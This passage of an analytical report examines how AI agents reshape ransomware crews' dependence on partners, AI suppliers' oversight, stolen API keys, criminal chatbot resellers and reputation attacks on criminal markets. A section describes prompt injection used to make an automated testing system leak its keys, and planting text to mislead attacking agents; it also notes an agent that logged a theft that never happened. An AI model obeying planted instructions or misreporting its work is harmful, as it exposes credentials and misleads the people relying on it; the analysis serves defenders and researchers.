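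Incident response companies could provide better figures fairly easily. They see attacks on all sorts of victims, including unremarkable ones, and could record in every case whether the commands showed signs of an agent. Bitdefender's timing test might work for this if someone first tried it on attacks known to be manual. Attackers could defeat the test by adding random delays, but this would slow the agent somewhat.

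The number of people behind each attack is even less certain. Anthropic's case seems to have involved one person, while Sophos believes that Aur0ra's leading members tested their tools with AI and then gave similar technology to associates. The Hacker News reports that the group behind the INC and Gentlemen attacks was still supplying equipment to several partners. The Rhysida affiliate still relied on Rhysida for its ransomware and leak site. These attackers used agents for much of the technical work but still dealt with other criminals.

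## How automation can reduce the need for partners

An attacker who can give work to an agent has less need to trust strangers. An agent takes no share of the ransom, doesn't leave for a rival service, and can't inform on its owner in exchange for a shorter sentence. A small crew that relies on agents also has less to rebuild after a seizure, because it can copy its software to another machine and carry on. By contrast, LockBit had working servers again within a week of Operation Cronos but was still advertising for affiliates ten months later.

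If agents replace partners, efforts to disrupt trust will have fewer relationships to damage. Whether agents replace partners or just make the same people more productive depends partly on how burdensome it is for criminals to deal with each other.

### Make or buy

Lawful companies face a similar choice between doing work themselves and buying it from outside. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that they do some of it themselves because buying has costs beyond the price. A buyer has to find out what suppliers charge and negotiate a contract for each purchase, whereas an employee agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits. But managers make more mistakes as they take on more work. A company therefore stops growing when doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it.

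According to Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), companies usually buy generic things that many suppliers can provide. They are more likely to do a task themselves if it requires an investment that would lose much of its value with a different partner. Such an investment makes the buyer and supplier depend on each other, and either may stop cooperating if circumstances change and a lot of money is at stake.

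An attacker can buy stolen passwords from many sellers, so he depends little on any one of them. An affiliate in the middle of an attack depends much more on his operator, as RansomHub's affiliates discovered when its chat portals vanished during their negotiations. Criminals can't go to court as a last resort, which would limit what a partner could threaten, so they have more reason than lawful businesses to do work themselves when it would otherwise make them depend heavily on a partner. Until recently that meant hiring people, as Conti did, and employees can leak or inform just as partners can.

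Suppose an attacker can hire a specialist for $20,000. The specialist has a 5% chance of exposing him, which would cost him $1 million, and a 10% chance of keeping the fee and doing nothing. These risks add $50,000 and $2,000 to the expected cost, for a total of $72,000. An AI agent might cost $5,000 to run and lose the attacker another $30,000 through its mistakes, so at $35,000 it is the better choice. But if the chance of exposure were only 1%, the specialist would cost $32,000 and the attacker would hire the specialist instead. The two options cost the same when the chance of exposure is 1.3%.

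Police pressure may encourage criminals to adopt agents, even ones that work badly, because fear of infiltration discourages them from dealing with each other. Coase described a similar effect of sales taxes, which encourage companies to do work themselves because the tax applies only when they buy from another company.

However, agents could also make deals with partners easier. Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of managing work within a company and the cost of buying it from others. The telephone, for example, could make companies larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that shared language has so far shaped criminal markets, but that better translation could let criminals find workers and customers in other countries. A criminal who used AI for this might end up with more partners.

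### Eight partners or two

Suppose a crew has eight partners, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The crew's chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With two partners, it is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Replacing six people with agents would therefore remove more than two-thirds of this risk.

Having fewer partners helps less if their risks are linked, because one seizure can expose everyone who uses the same forum or control panel. If that were the only danger, the crew would have a 5% chance of exposure whether it had eight partners or two. In a mixed case, police might have a 3% chance of seizing a server that all the partners use, and each partner's separate risks might bring his total chance of exposure to 5%. The crew's chance of exposure would then be about 18% with eight partners and 7% with two. Dropping six partners would reduce it by 11 percentage points, compared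 with 24 if the risks were independent.

The remaining partners may also know more about the crew. If taking over the others' work raised each partner's chance of exposing the crew from 5% to 18.5%, two partners would be as likely to expose it as eight were before. Even if each partner's chance stayed at 5%, exposure could do more damage, just as an operator can do more damage to an affiliate than a broker who sold him one login. At 5%, the crew gains nothing by cutting its partners from eight to two if exposure then does about three and a half times as much damage.

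A crew may also use the time it saves to attack more victims. If the 5% risk applies to each partner in each attack, using two partners in four attacks creates the same 34% risk as using eight partners in one. Automation could therefore lower a crew's risk per victim without lowering its overall risk.

Agents also leave records. The Rhysida affiliate's server held the files his agent used to resume its work, along with copies of Rhysida's ransomware and data stolen from organisations in the United States, Europe, India, Brazil and Indonesia. IntelFusions reports that CloudSEK warned victims and national response teams before it published its findings. An attacker with a private backup of such files could recover quickly from a seizure, but investigators who find the files may learn as much from them as they would from an informant.

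### Who drops whom

Agents could change the relationship between operators and affiliates in several ways, and each would have different consequences for the police.

An operator could replace its affiliates with AI agents and carry out the attacks itself. LockBit had 194 affiliates before Operation Cronos, but an operator with good agents might need only a few people to supervise them. Police would have hardly any affiliates to frighten, and undercover officers couldn't join as recruits. But one seizure could stop all of the operator's attacks at once.

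Alternatively, an affiliate could drop the operator, use agents to build what he needs and keep the whole ransom. He would lose only one partner, but it would be the one who knew most about him. Police would have no central control panel to seize, so they would have to investigate each crew separately.

Or both could stay and attack more victims. They would have about as many partners as before and deal with them more often. An operation like Cronos should then work at least as well as it did against LockBit, because the operator's servers would hold records of more attacks.

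| Arrangement | Ties between people | Likely effect of an operation like Cronos |
|---|---|---|
| Operator replaces affiliates | Fall from dozens or hundreds to a few | Few affiliates to frighten, but a seizure could stop every attack |
| Affiliate drops operator | Each affiliate loses one well-informed partner | No shared records to seize, so police must pursue each crew |
| Both stay and attack more | Similar number, with more frequent dealings | Similar loss of trust, and more victims in the seized records |

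No published case shows an operator replacing its affiliates with automation. Aur0ra's leading members had the technology to try, but they apparently shared it with their associates instead. Sharing it probably makes the associates more dependent on them.

According to Markovic, Sophos says that AI can reduce the technical skill an attacker needs. An operator could then recruit beginners and replace them easily if they left. But police officers can pose as beginners more easily than as experts, so a group that recruits beginners would be easier to infiltrate.

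The need for supervision may stop operators from replacing affiliates with agents. According to figures in The Hacker News, the server used by affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen held about 130 messages for each organisation they targeted. At that rate, an operator attacking 1,000 organisations would have 130,000 messages to deal with. He could let the agents make more decisions, but they might then lose decryption keys, as JadePuffer's did, or attack a target that attracts the attention of several governments. In Coase's theory, management problems like these limit the size of companies. Affiliates supervise their own work, and their share of the ransom gives them a good reason to do it well.

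The best example of an affiliate dropping an operator is Azazel, as he is known, who worked with The Gentlemen. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes two exposed servers that CloudSEK found, holding several terabytes of data stolen from victims in six countries. Azazel had set up his own leak site, Leakned, where he extorted more than two dozen victims without giving The Gentlemen a share. He used an AI coding assistant to manage his own equipment and in an attack on a medical-imaging company.

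AI probably didn't make this betrayal possible. CloudSEK judged Azazel far more skilled than a typical affiliate, and found that he had used the assistant against only one group of victims. He also owned an unusual amount of storage, while most of The Gentlemen's affiliates rented theirs. Extortion over stolen data may have mattered more than AI, because a victim who pays for secrecy doesn't need an operator's decryption tool. Azazel kept working with The Gentlemen while cheating them, so he evidently still found the partnership useful.

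The other cases involved both an affiliate and an operator. The Rhysida affiliate still used Rhysida's ransomware and leak site. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes affiliates of two brands running a single AI-driven operation. Affiliates who work with two operators can leave either one more easily, but police might identify them from either operator's servers.

These cases can't show which arrangement is most common. An operator with no affiliates wouldn't need to advertise for recruits or give outsiders a control panel, so researchers would have fewer ways to notice it. Some attackers, like the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 report, may never have worked with an operator.

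### A gang in a box

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, which they use to look for early signs of change rather than as predictions. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", a single person runs a largely automated "crime gang in a box". They expect even this gang to need some human labour, because its tools would be unreliable and the police and technology companies would keep interfering. Rival gangs would also compete for infected computers, servers and ways to receive payment.

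Someone would probably sell automated gangs on forums, so a criminal who no longer needed a crew would still need an honest supplier. He might find an automated gang even harder to judge than a batch of stolen card numbers, because its faults might not show until the middle of an attack.

In their more modest future, "Vibercrime", criminals adopt AI here and there, but cybercrime keeps its present structure. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking a model for software in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code. A group would need fewer staff to get started, and one programmer could work for several groups at once. Each group would have fewer members, but the arrest of a shared programmer could expose all of those groups. Beginners would also flood the market with bad software, giving buyers another reason to distrust sellers they didn't know.

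Hughes and colleagues found elements of both futures in forum discussions, though on a much more ordinary scale. They also found that newcomers valued the friendships and sense of identity that came with learning to hack as much as the skills themselves. These newcomers may keep partners they no longer need for the work.

Hilt and McArdle of Trend Micro forecast a much bigger change, from "Cybercrime-as-a-Service" to "Cybercrime-as-a-Sidekick", in which agents coordinate work that criminals now buy as separate services. They expect AI to improve existing attacks first. Criminals would then buy and sell agents in dedicated marketplaces, and eventually some criminal businesses would run without their creators. These businesses' infrastructure would spread across many hijacked servers and rebuild itself when police took part of it offline.

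Equipment that repairs itself would weaken takedowns, but perhaps not by much, because criminals already rebuild quickly. Half of the booters that returned after the December 2022 takedowns did so within 19 hours, yet they lost most of their visitors. Using agents to rebuild faster wouldn't bring those visitors back. It would be more useful to a crew with no customers or affiliates to lose. The marketplaces in the forecast would also create new dealings between strangers, at least until criminals could build good agents of their own.

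Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, and some of its evidence that they are feasible comes from its own prototypes. One prototype sorts through stolen data, identifies valuable victims and writes extortion emails to their executives. The prototypes are useful evidence of what software can do, but they don't show that criminals would make more money by changing their methods.

In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals are seldom short of victims to break into, so agents that break in faster don't solve their main problem. When Cl0p used a single software flaw to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims, it showed signs of struggling to deal with them all. Lyne and MacColl therefore expect AI to help first with sorting stolen data and putting pressure on victims. One group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to search stolen data for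 material to use in negotiations.

This could reduce a crew's need for negotiators and analysts. But Lyne and MacColl suggest that if the method works, specialists may sell it as a service, which would give criminals another partner to deal with.

In both forecasts, criminals change their methods when the old ones stop being profitable. Hilt and McArdle think this will happen soon because ransomware succeeds less often than it used to. Lyne and MacColl think proven methods are still more profitable than new ones. The payment figures for 2025 give both views some support, because attackers earned less per claimed victim but roughly as much in total. If total income also fell, more attackers would have reason to try new methods.

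### The partners who remain

A crew that uses agents for all its technical work may still want to buy access from a broker. Williamson would expect people to buy generic goods like passwords, and a login for under $100 may cost less than an agent's failed attempts to find one. Attackers who don't care whom they attack can probably manage without a broker, because agents have already collected logins from hundreds of organisations. An attacker who wants to break into a particular wealthy company has fewer ways in and may have to pay a broker who already has access. If he pays a flat fee, the relationship can end with the sale, so a broker is one of the less dangerous partners to keep.

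Laundering is harder to do alone. An agent can send coins from one address to another, but the attacker still needs a person or company willing to exchange them for spendable money. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* describes how researchers found the negotiation in which an Aurora victim agreed to pay. With TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, they followed the payment into a larger network laundering money from several victims. A launderer may serve many crews, so attackers who don't know each other can share a risk of exposure.

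The attacker also has to persuade the victim that he'll keep his word. An operator's brand can help, as Lyne and MacColl point out, but an affiliate who leaves has to do without it. Suppose a company would pay $1 million to be certain of getting its files back. If it thinks a well-known group is 90% likely to keep its promise, it should pay no more than $900,000. The affiliate owes the operator 20% of that and keeps $720,000. If the company thinks an unknown attacker is only 60% likely to keep his promise, it should pay no more than $600,000, so he makes less than the affiliate even though he keeps all of it. To make as much alone, he would need victims to think he was 72% likely to keep his promise, which is four-fifths of the figure for the well-known group.

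Police can change this comparison by damaging the brand. If victims gave the well-known group only a 70% chance of keeping its promise, the affiliate's share would fall to $560,000 and he would earn more alone. An operation like Cronos could therefore encourage affiliates to become independent, with or without AI. They would earn less than they did under a trusted brand, which would be a success for the police, but they would also be harder to find.

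An unknown attacker could also use agents to decrypt sample files for many victims, to show them that he has a working key. He can use AI to find the most damaging documents in the stolen data too, and a victim that is frightened enough may pay someone it barely trusts. If the documents raise a company's possible loss from $1 million to $2 million, a 60% chance that he'll keep his word is worth $1.2 million to the company, which is more than a guarantee would have been worth before.

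More criminals now have a use for stolen data after the victim has paid. A market called Leak Bazaar opened in March 2026 to make money from data taken in ransomware attacks. If AI makes old data easier to search and sell, victims will have even less reason to believe that an attacker has deleted it. An attacker's established brand can't solve this problem, since files seized from LockBit included data from victims who had paid.

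### Did AI cause the fragmentation since 2024?

Ransomware's spread across many small groups began too early for agents to be the main cause, although it is what one would expect if agents had made partners less necessary. LockBit and BlackCat lost their dominance in early 2024, well over a year before Anthropic described an agent doing much of the work of extortion. Lyne and MacColl note that Black Basta's leaked chats, published in February 2025, show members using ChatGPT to write deceptive emails, fix code and check stolen email addresses. This may have saved time, but it is unlikely to have let an affiliate leave his operator.

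The later changes also don't follow the spread of agents closely. The ten largest brands' share of victims rose in early 2026, just as forum members were adopting Claude for coding on a large scale, and then fell sharply by the autumn. Criminals may have needed several months to learn to work independently, but an explanation that allows for a delay of any length would fit almost any pattern.

AI is a more plausible cause of the fragmentation in mid-2026. By then several groups were using agents inside victims' networks, and one of them, Aur0ra, was a new brand. But Aur0ra doesn't explain the other new brands, and security companies still found such cases unusual. In November 2026, Baciu described the 3AM attack, which combined human and agent work, as the first of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated. Distrust of large brands could also have produced many of the same small groups.

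Bitcoin's ledger could help investigators tell these explanations apart. If agents are replacing partners, attackers who use them should split their ransoms between fewer people than other attackers do. If agents are only helping the same people work faster, the ransoms should be divided much as before. Investigators could check this by comparing payments from both kinds of attack, using cases where they have already identified who owned the addresses.

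## How AI suppliers and tools create new weak points

An attacker who splits a ransom with fewer people has dropped some partners, but he may still depend on others who get no share. If his agent runs on a commercial model, the company providing it receives every instruction he gives the agent and can close his account. He may have bought that account from a thief, and the agent may be keeping notes that could help convict him.

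Criminals can keep each other honest by holding compromising secrets about each other, and an accomplice who goes to the police usually incriminates himself. An attacker has no such hold over OpenAI or Google, and reporting him to the police would protect the company's reputation.

### What an AI company can see

An agent decides what to do next by sending the results of its last command back to the model. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier receives those results too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers picked these from a larger group of banned accounts because they had enough detail to match the users' behaviour to known attack techniques. About 80% of the users had worked with Claude Code.

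Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. But Guru and colleagues rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, partly because more users asked for help during live attacks. Better detection may also explain some of the rise.

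Attackers who follow this trend reveal more than the tools they ask a model to write. By letting an agent run an attack, they also reveal the victim, the stolen passwords and what they plan to do next.

Users also reveal information about themselves to AI suppliers. In conversations from a scam network advertising jobs in Cambodia, OpenAI found references to apparent detention, escape attempts and the risk of prosecution for people forced to work there. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates and knew that one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company.

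### Bans, referrals and returns

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That total includes scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking. The company bans the accounts and sometimes shares its findings with partners. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes bans on accounts that were used to develop malware and probably belonged to Russian-speaking criminal groups. OpenAI made the connection because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

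Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic banned several sets of accounts whose users it suspected of being ShinyHunters affiliates. Each group had its own tools and ways of working, and the groups didn't appear to be connected, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. It also contacted authorities, other companies and victims. If many crews use the same AI company, one investigation by that company can expose them all, just as seizing a shared control panel can.

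The bans didn't stop ShinyHunters, which claimed to have stolen data on every FBI employee in September 2026. The people behind the claimed theft may not have been the ones Anthropic banned. It also isn't clear whether Anthropic's information helped police find Rey or the suspect arrested in the Netherlands.

Criminals can also depend on a supplier when their malware uses a commercial AI model. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro report by Ciancaglini and Sancho, summarises Google's November 2025 account of two malicious programs that request new code from commercial models while running. One uses Gemini, Google's own model, and seemed unfinished. The other requests code from Gemini or Claude to search an infected computer for data. Each program needs an API key, a code that identifies a paying customer to the AI company. If the company cancels the key, every infected machine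 using that key loses this function. Ciancaglini and Sancho call this a kill switch and doubt that such malware will become common.

There is much less evidence about how quickly banned users return. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation, probably Russian, had come back after an earlier ban. In the clearest case, Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. Anthropic says that when it banned those accounts, Alibaba "quickly" moved its traffic to a second set, but doesn't say how many hours or days this took. A ransomware crew needs far fewer accounts, so one that had bought spares could presumably return just as fast.

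A ban alone therefore works much like the seizure of a server, interrupting the attacker's work until he replaces what he has lost. If the company also passes his messages to the police, it raises q, his risk of exposure, and he can't undo that by opening a new account. But the attacker also learns from a ban that he has been noticed, so if it comes before the police are ready, he has time to destroy evidence.

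Attackers can keep any one model maker from seeing a whole attack by using models from several. According to Markovic, the Aur0ra attackers began by using Anthropic's models almost exclusively, then added models from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Sophos thinks they may have switched because they had moved from building tools to breaking into networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages. However, the Aur0ra attackers reached all these models through Cursor, so the company that runs Cursor may have been able to see more than any of the model makers.

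### Buying access from strangers

An attacker who doesn't want an account in his own name can steal someone else's access. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run attacks that are billed to the owner and appear to be the owner's activity. A politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys for a month. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks.

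A stolen key doesn't hide everything, though. The suspected affiliates used a victim's key to attack a French shop chain, and one of them also used it to work on his own online shop for stolen card details, which posed as a French police website. Using the same key for personal projects and attacks can help an investigator connect the two, even if the account belongs to someone else.

Most people who want stolen access have to buy it, so they face the old problem of dishonest sellers. Hughes and colleagues noticed an increase in obvious scams on forums after January 2026, as did forum members. The scammers generally pretended to resell access to Claude or upgrades to its most expensive subscription. The researchers don't put a number on the increase, but it began just as members were adopting Claude for coding on a large scale, which suddenly gave scammers many more potential victims.

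A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some customers were probably just looking for a discount, but any attacker among them would have given the group his login and the details of whatever he had asked the model to do.

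Products sold as AI models for criminals are often not what they claim to be. WormGPT, the first to become well known, closed in August 2023, but other sellers still use its name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the current versions share no code with the original and are often a new front end for commercial models such as Grok or Mixtral. Rapid7 calls many smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services. These cost from a few dozen dollars, and their sellers can drop a name after a failure and start again under another, as scammers on forums do.

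Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, is a more serious product. Its seller claims that it runs on his own equipment, which would keep customers' requests away from AI companies. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined Xanthorox and concluded that it almost certainly doesn't run on his equipment, and that it disguises customers' requests and sends them to one or more mainstream models, including Google's. Its operator reportedly went into business after falling out with partners who were trying to profit from the WormGPT name.

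Xanthorox customers have two suppliers to worry about, the seller and Google, but think they have only one. The seller knows how they pay and what they ask for. Google may also see their requests, although it would probably know only the seller's account. If Google closed that account, every customer could lose the service at once.

Rapid7 accepts that some of these products do remove restrictions, and Ciancaglini and Sancho consider Xanthorox more powerful than the unrestricted models that people can download. A falsely labelled product may even be better than an honest one, since a disguised Google model can be worth more to a criminal than a model the seller really does run on their own hardware. But buyers can't tell which products are good, and it follows from Akerlof's argument about used cars that they will refuse to pay much for any of them.

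Fake products probably harm beginners most, since the Aur0ra attackers and the Rhysida affiliate managed with ordinary coding assistants.

### The agent's notes as evidence

Police can read the notes an agent keeps between sessions, which are often in plain language, whereas they have to persuade a human partner to talk.

The Rhysida affiliate's handover notes helped to settle who he was. On 25 November 2026 the security company Hunt.io attributed some of the same servers to a Chinese-speaking crew using tools that Russian speakers had written. But IntelFusions reports that CloudSEK argued from the Russian notes and the copies of Rhysida's ransomware that he was a Russian-speaking affiliate of Rhysida. The handover files also listed connection details for more than a hundred databases, which would have helped investigators work out whom to warn. Someone could fake such notes to mislead investigators,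 but would have to keep up the pretence through months of everyday work.

The Aur0ra affiliate's files included his conversations with Cursor and a complete attack plan in Russian, according to CloudSEK (2026). Victims appeared on the leak site between two weeks and about two months after he gained access. CloudSEK took this as evidence that he was carrying out the extortion himself, not selling access.

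The most damaging evidence against him, though, came from a key inside the ransomware program. It let CloudSEK read the negotiation that led it to Aur0ra's laundering network. The payment address held seven bitcoins, probably from several victims. CloudSEK and TRM Labs traced four payments, each split differently, from 21/79 to 46/54. A source told CloudSEK that affiliates negotiate their share for each victim, which gives the two sides a new reason to argue after every attack. Investigators could have learned all this even if the affiliate had never used AI.

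An attacker's conversation with an agent can reveal what he was trying to do. A list of typed commands shows that someone searched a server, but the conversation may show that he was looking for backups so that the victim would have to pay. Prosecutors who need to prove intent would find that useful.

Other attackers have kept even fuller records. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who ran about a dozen agents inside a customer's network in May 2026 to write and test malware. The agents produced nearly 80 components and saved every result under version control, so Sophos could see how each component had developed. The attacker later used the agents' work to deploy ransomware and steal data. All of Panwar's evidence about the Chinese-speaking criminal with a fleet of coding agents came from one exposed server, whose files included transcripts of the agents' sessions.

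An attacker can encrypt or delete the records his agent keeps. But the agent has to be able to read its notes while it works, and if he deletes them, he has to explain the job again. Deleting his own copy also doesn't remove the requests an AI company has stored. Investigators can't assume that everything in an agent's notes is true, however. JadePuffer's agent recorded a data theft for which Sysdig found no evidence.

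### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

An agent may obey a note in a victim's files that a human accomplice would ignore, such as "stop and send your passwords to this address". This is because the agent reads its owner's instructions and the victim's files as text in the same conversation and can confuse the two.

A Russian-speaking extortionist has already used this weakness against an AI business, according to Anthropic. He planted instructions in material that the company's automated testing system would read, and the system exposed its login details, including keys for several AI providers. He then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

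Defenders can plant text too, as somebody apparently did on the decoy machine that JadePuffer's agent broke into. This text might direct an agent to a fake server, where the agent would waste time and show the defenders how it works. One well-chosen text might also work against many attackers, because crews that have never met may use the same model.

Planted text wouldn't have to succeed often. Suppose an agent reads 200 files in each network it enters, one file in 100 contains planted text, and each planted text has a 10% chance of misleading it. The chance that the agent is misled at least once in a given network is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over ten networks, it is about 86%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but a model that has learned to ignore one planted instruction might ignore them all.

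Attackers can protect themselves by approving every step the agent takes, as the affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen did, but they then lose much of the time it was supposed to save. Defenders also have to be careful, because a company's own agents may read the same files and follow the same instructions.

Criminals deter each other from cheating with threats, deposits and the risk of a ruined reputation. These methods don't work on an AI agent, because it has no motive when it goes wrong, so an attacker who uses one can only check its work.

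### Running the model at home

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's oversight, remove several of these weak points because no AI company can close an account or read the requests. For example, Anthropic banned a user who had built a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service with Claude's help. The finished system ran on models hosted on the service's own premises, so the ban ended the user's access to Claude but did not affect the surveillance. A ransomware crew could likewise build its tools with a commercial model and run its attacks with a downloaded one.

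Many people use open-weight models through a website or service run by the maker, which can see their requests. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly selected people using coding agents, including OpenCode. The forwarded material included live login details for a Russian government database.

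Anthropic competes with both companies and doesn't report finding a ransomware crew among the forwarded requests. But if the accusation is right, an attacker who chose a Chinese model to avoid American companies could still have an American company reading his messages.

| How the attacker gets his model | Who may see his requests | Who can cut him off |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with an AI company | The AI company | The AI company |
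| Stolen key | The AI company, which may take him for the key's owner | The AI company or the key's owner |
| Reseller or criminal chatbot | The seller, and often an AI company behind him | Either of them |
| Open-weight model on its maker's service | The maker, and anyone it forwards requests to | The maker |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Possibly the hosting company | The hosting company |
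| Open-weight model on his own machine | No outside supplier | Nobody, unless police seize the machine |

The last two options take money and skill. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members considered models they could run themselves slower and much less useful than commercial ones, and complained about the equipment this required. One attraction was that a downloaded model never changes, so if someone finds a way around its restrictions, the maker can't fix the copies people already have.

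The expense of renting a server to run an open-weight model would discourage a teenager more than a ransomware affiliate. Suppose a server powerful enough to run a good model costs $20 an hour. Running it continuously for 30 days would cost $14,400, which is less than 4% of the $400,000 median payment in Coveware's recent cases. The attacker would still need a hosting company willing to rent to him, and that company would have payment records.

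Lower ability is a bigger drawback, but it is temporary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a commercial model has a new ability and its maker keeps criminals from using it, criminals should be able to get the same ability from a downloaded model about half a year later. A supplier's control can therefore hold for roughly that long, though it will fail sooner if criminals get in with stolen keys and last longer against those who can't run a large model themselves.

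For some of the attacks described earlier, that time has already passed. The Aur0ra attackers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic had released it the previous September. If open-weight models were the same distance behind then, they reached a similar level at about the time of the attacks. Test results may exaggerate how well these models would do in a real network, where an agent has to keep track of a long job. Even so, stricter controls on Claude today would not stop criminals from downloading an open-weight model with similar abilities.

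While the gap lasts, controls can still keep attackers about half a year behind. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses with the newest models before most criminals have equally good tools. The gap also keeps some attackers on commercial services, where companies can see them, because they consider the better model worth the risk.

The gap could shrink if AI companies fail to stop rivals from copying their models. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to copying by Alibaba, and warns that a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. It also reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. Criminals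 can do the same, so one company's strict controls may only send them to a less careful competitor.

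## False identities, reputation and police use of AI

A forum account with a year of sensible posts used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent a year on it. A language model can now write those posts. This takes far less ability than breaking into a network, so even a small downloaded model should be able to do it. Scammers can use such accounts to look reliable, and police can use them to join a market or to fill it with sellers who never deliver.

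### Sybil attacks and slander

Researchers proposed attacking criminals' reputations long before chatbots could help. For *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth*, Franklin, Paxson and colleagues (2007) recorded seven months of public messages in chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacked computers. The channels' administrators gave "verified status" to people who had shown they could be trusted. Many members dealt only with verified people or made unverified people deliver first.

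Franklin and colleagues thought that finding servers and tracing suspects cost police too much, since markets often reopened under new managers. They suggested a Sybil attack as a cheaper alternative. The attacker would register many nicknames, ideally more than there were verified sellers, and get each one verified. Administrators verified people who gave away good card data, so the attacker could copy card numbers from one channel to another. He could also use each nickname to praise the others. He would then advertise goods under these nicknames, take payment and deliver nothing.

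A buyer can't tell the false sellers from the honest ones. If a channel has ten honest verified sellers and the attacker adds ten false ones, an offer of goods worth $100 to a buyer is worth only $50 on average, because half the sellers are false. With 30 false sellers, it is worth $25. Honest sellers who won't accept that price leave, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's example.

Franklin and colleagues also proposed slander, meaning false complaints against honest sellers. They imagined a market with one verified seller, Honest Harry, and one unverified seller, Dishonest Dale. Buyers pay Harry more because they expect him to deliver. Then some buyers complain falsely about Harry, and he loses his verified status. Other buyers now offer him less, but he refuses because his goods are as good as before. Those buyers either leave the market or try Dale, who may rob them.

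Deception was already common in the channels. Their automated service claimed to look up a card's credit limit but worked out an answer without consulting any database. Members entered 25,696 different card numbers, which Franklin and colleagues suspected the administrators were stealing. Use of the service generally grew over the seven months, perhaps because newcomers kept arriving who didn't know about the trick.

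The same turnover would help a Sybil attack, which works best on people who don't yet know anyone. In Computerworld's *Social engineering*, Franklin accepted that the attacks would hurt newcomers but not established relationships.

### The cost of doing it by hand

Copying card numbers between channels cost almost nothing. Deception was harder on later markets because they asked for deposits, held payments in escrow and usually accepted reviews only from customers.

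Décary-Hétu and Laferrière (2015), in *Discrediting Vendors In Online Criminal Markets*, considered using slander against people who sell stolen data. These sellers need ratings to do business with strangers, but outsiders can attack those ratings. Motherboard, a technology news site, pointed out that police using similar tactics in drug markets have to buy drugs to review them, so the dealer still gets paid. One seller on AlphaBay had received 800 positive reviews in a year, so a few complaints would have been barely noticeable.

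*Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* gives an example in which an attacker would need 254 one-star reviews, costing about $2,286 in total, to lower a seller's average rating by one star. That would raise the seller's predicted risk of leaving the market by 64%, so a 5% chance of leaving in a given month would become about 8%.

Lowering a seller's average from five stars to four takes one one-star review for every three five-star reviews, so 254 one-star reviews would be enough for a seller with about 760 five-star reviews. At the same price of $9 a review, doing this to a seller with 800 five-star reviews would cost about $2,400.

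That is cheap for a police force, but the prediction is based on sellers whose ratings differed for ordinary reasons, such as poor service. A slandered seller who still serves his regular customers well may stay in business. The police would also have to place 254 orders and write 254 complaints that don't look alike.

AI makes the complaints nearly free to write, but the orders still cost money. It should therefore help most with tasks that require only conversation, such as keeping up a false account for months or posing as a dozen witnesses in a dispute.

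### When anyone can write like an expert

Members of open forums already use AI to look more knowledgeable than they are. Hughes and colleagues found a growing number of poor-quality posts written to build reputation, often long, bulleted explanations of basic security ideas. In late 2025, one member mocked another who had changed his username and tone and begun posting as a cryptocurrency expert with a chatbot's help. A third member complained that he came to the forum for human interaction and could talk to a chatbot elsewhere.

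Some forum managers made this worse by adding chatbots to revive interest. By 2026, many members were also using AI to polish their writing, and posts had started to sound alike. On coding forums, people claimed they could recognise AI-written code by its style. But style is a poor test if honest members use the same tools, and anyone with a grudge can now make a new accusation that is hard to disprove.

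The complaints also concern only the accounts that members noticed. A persona good enough to pass as human wouldn't have attracted any.

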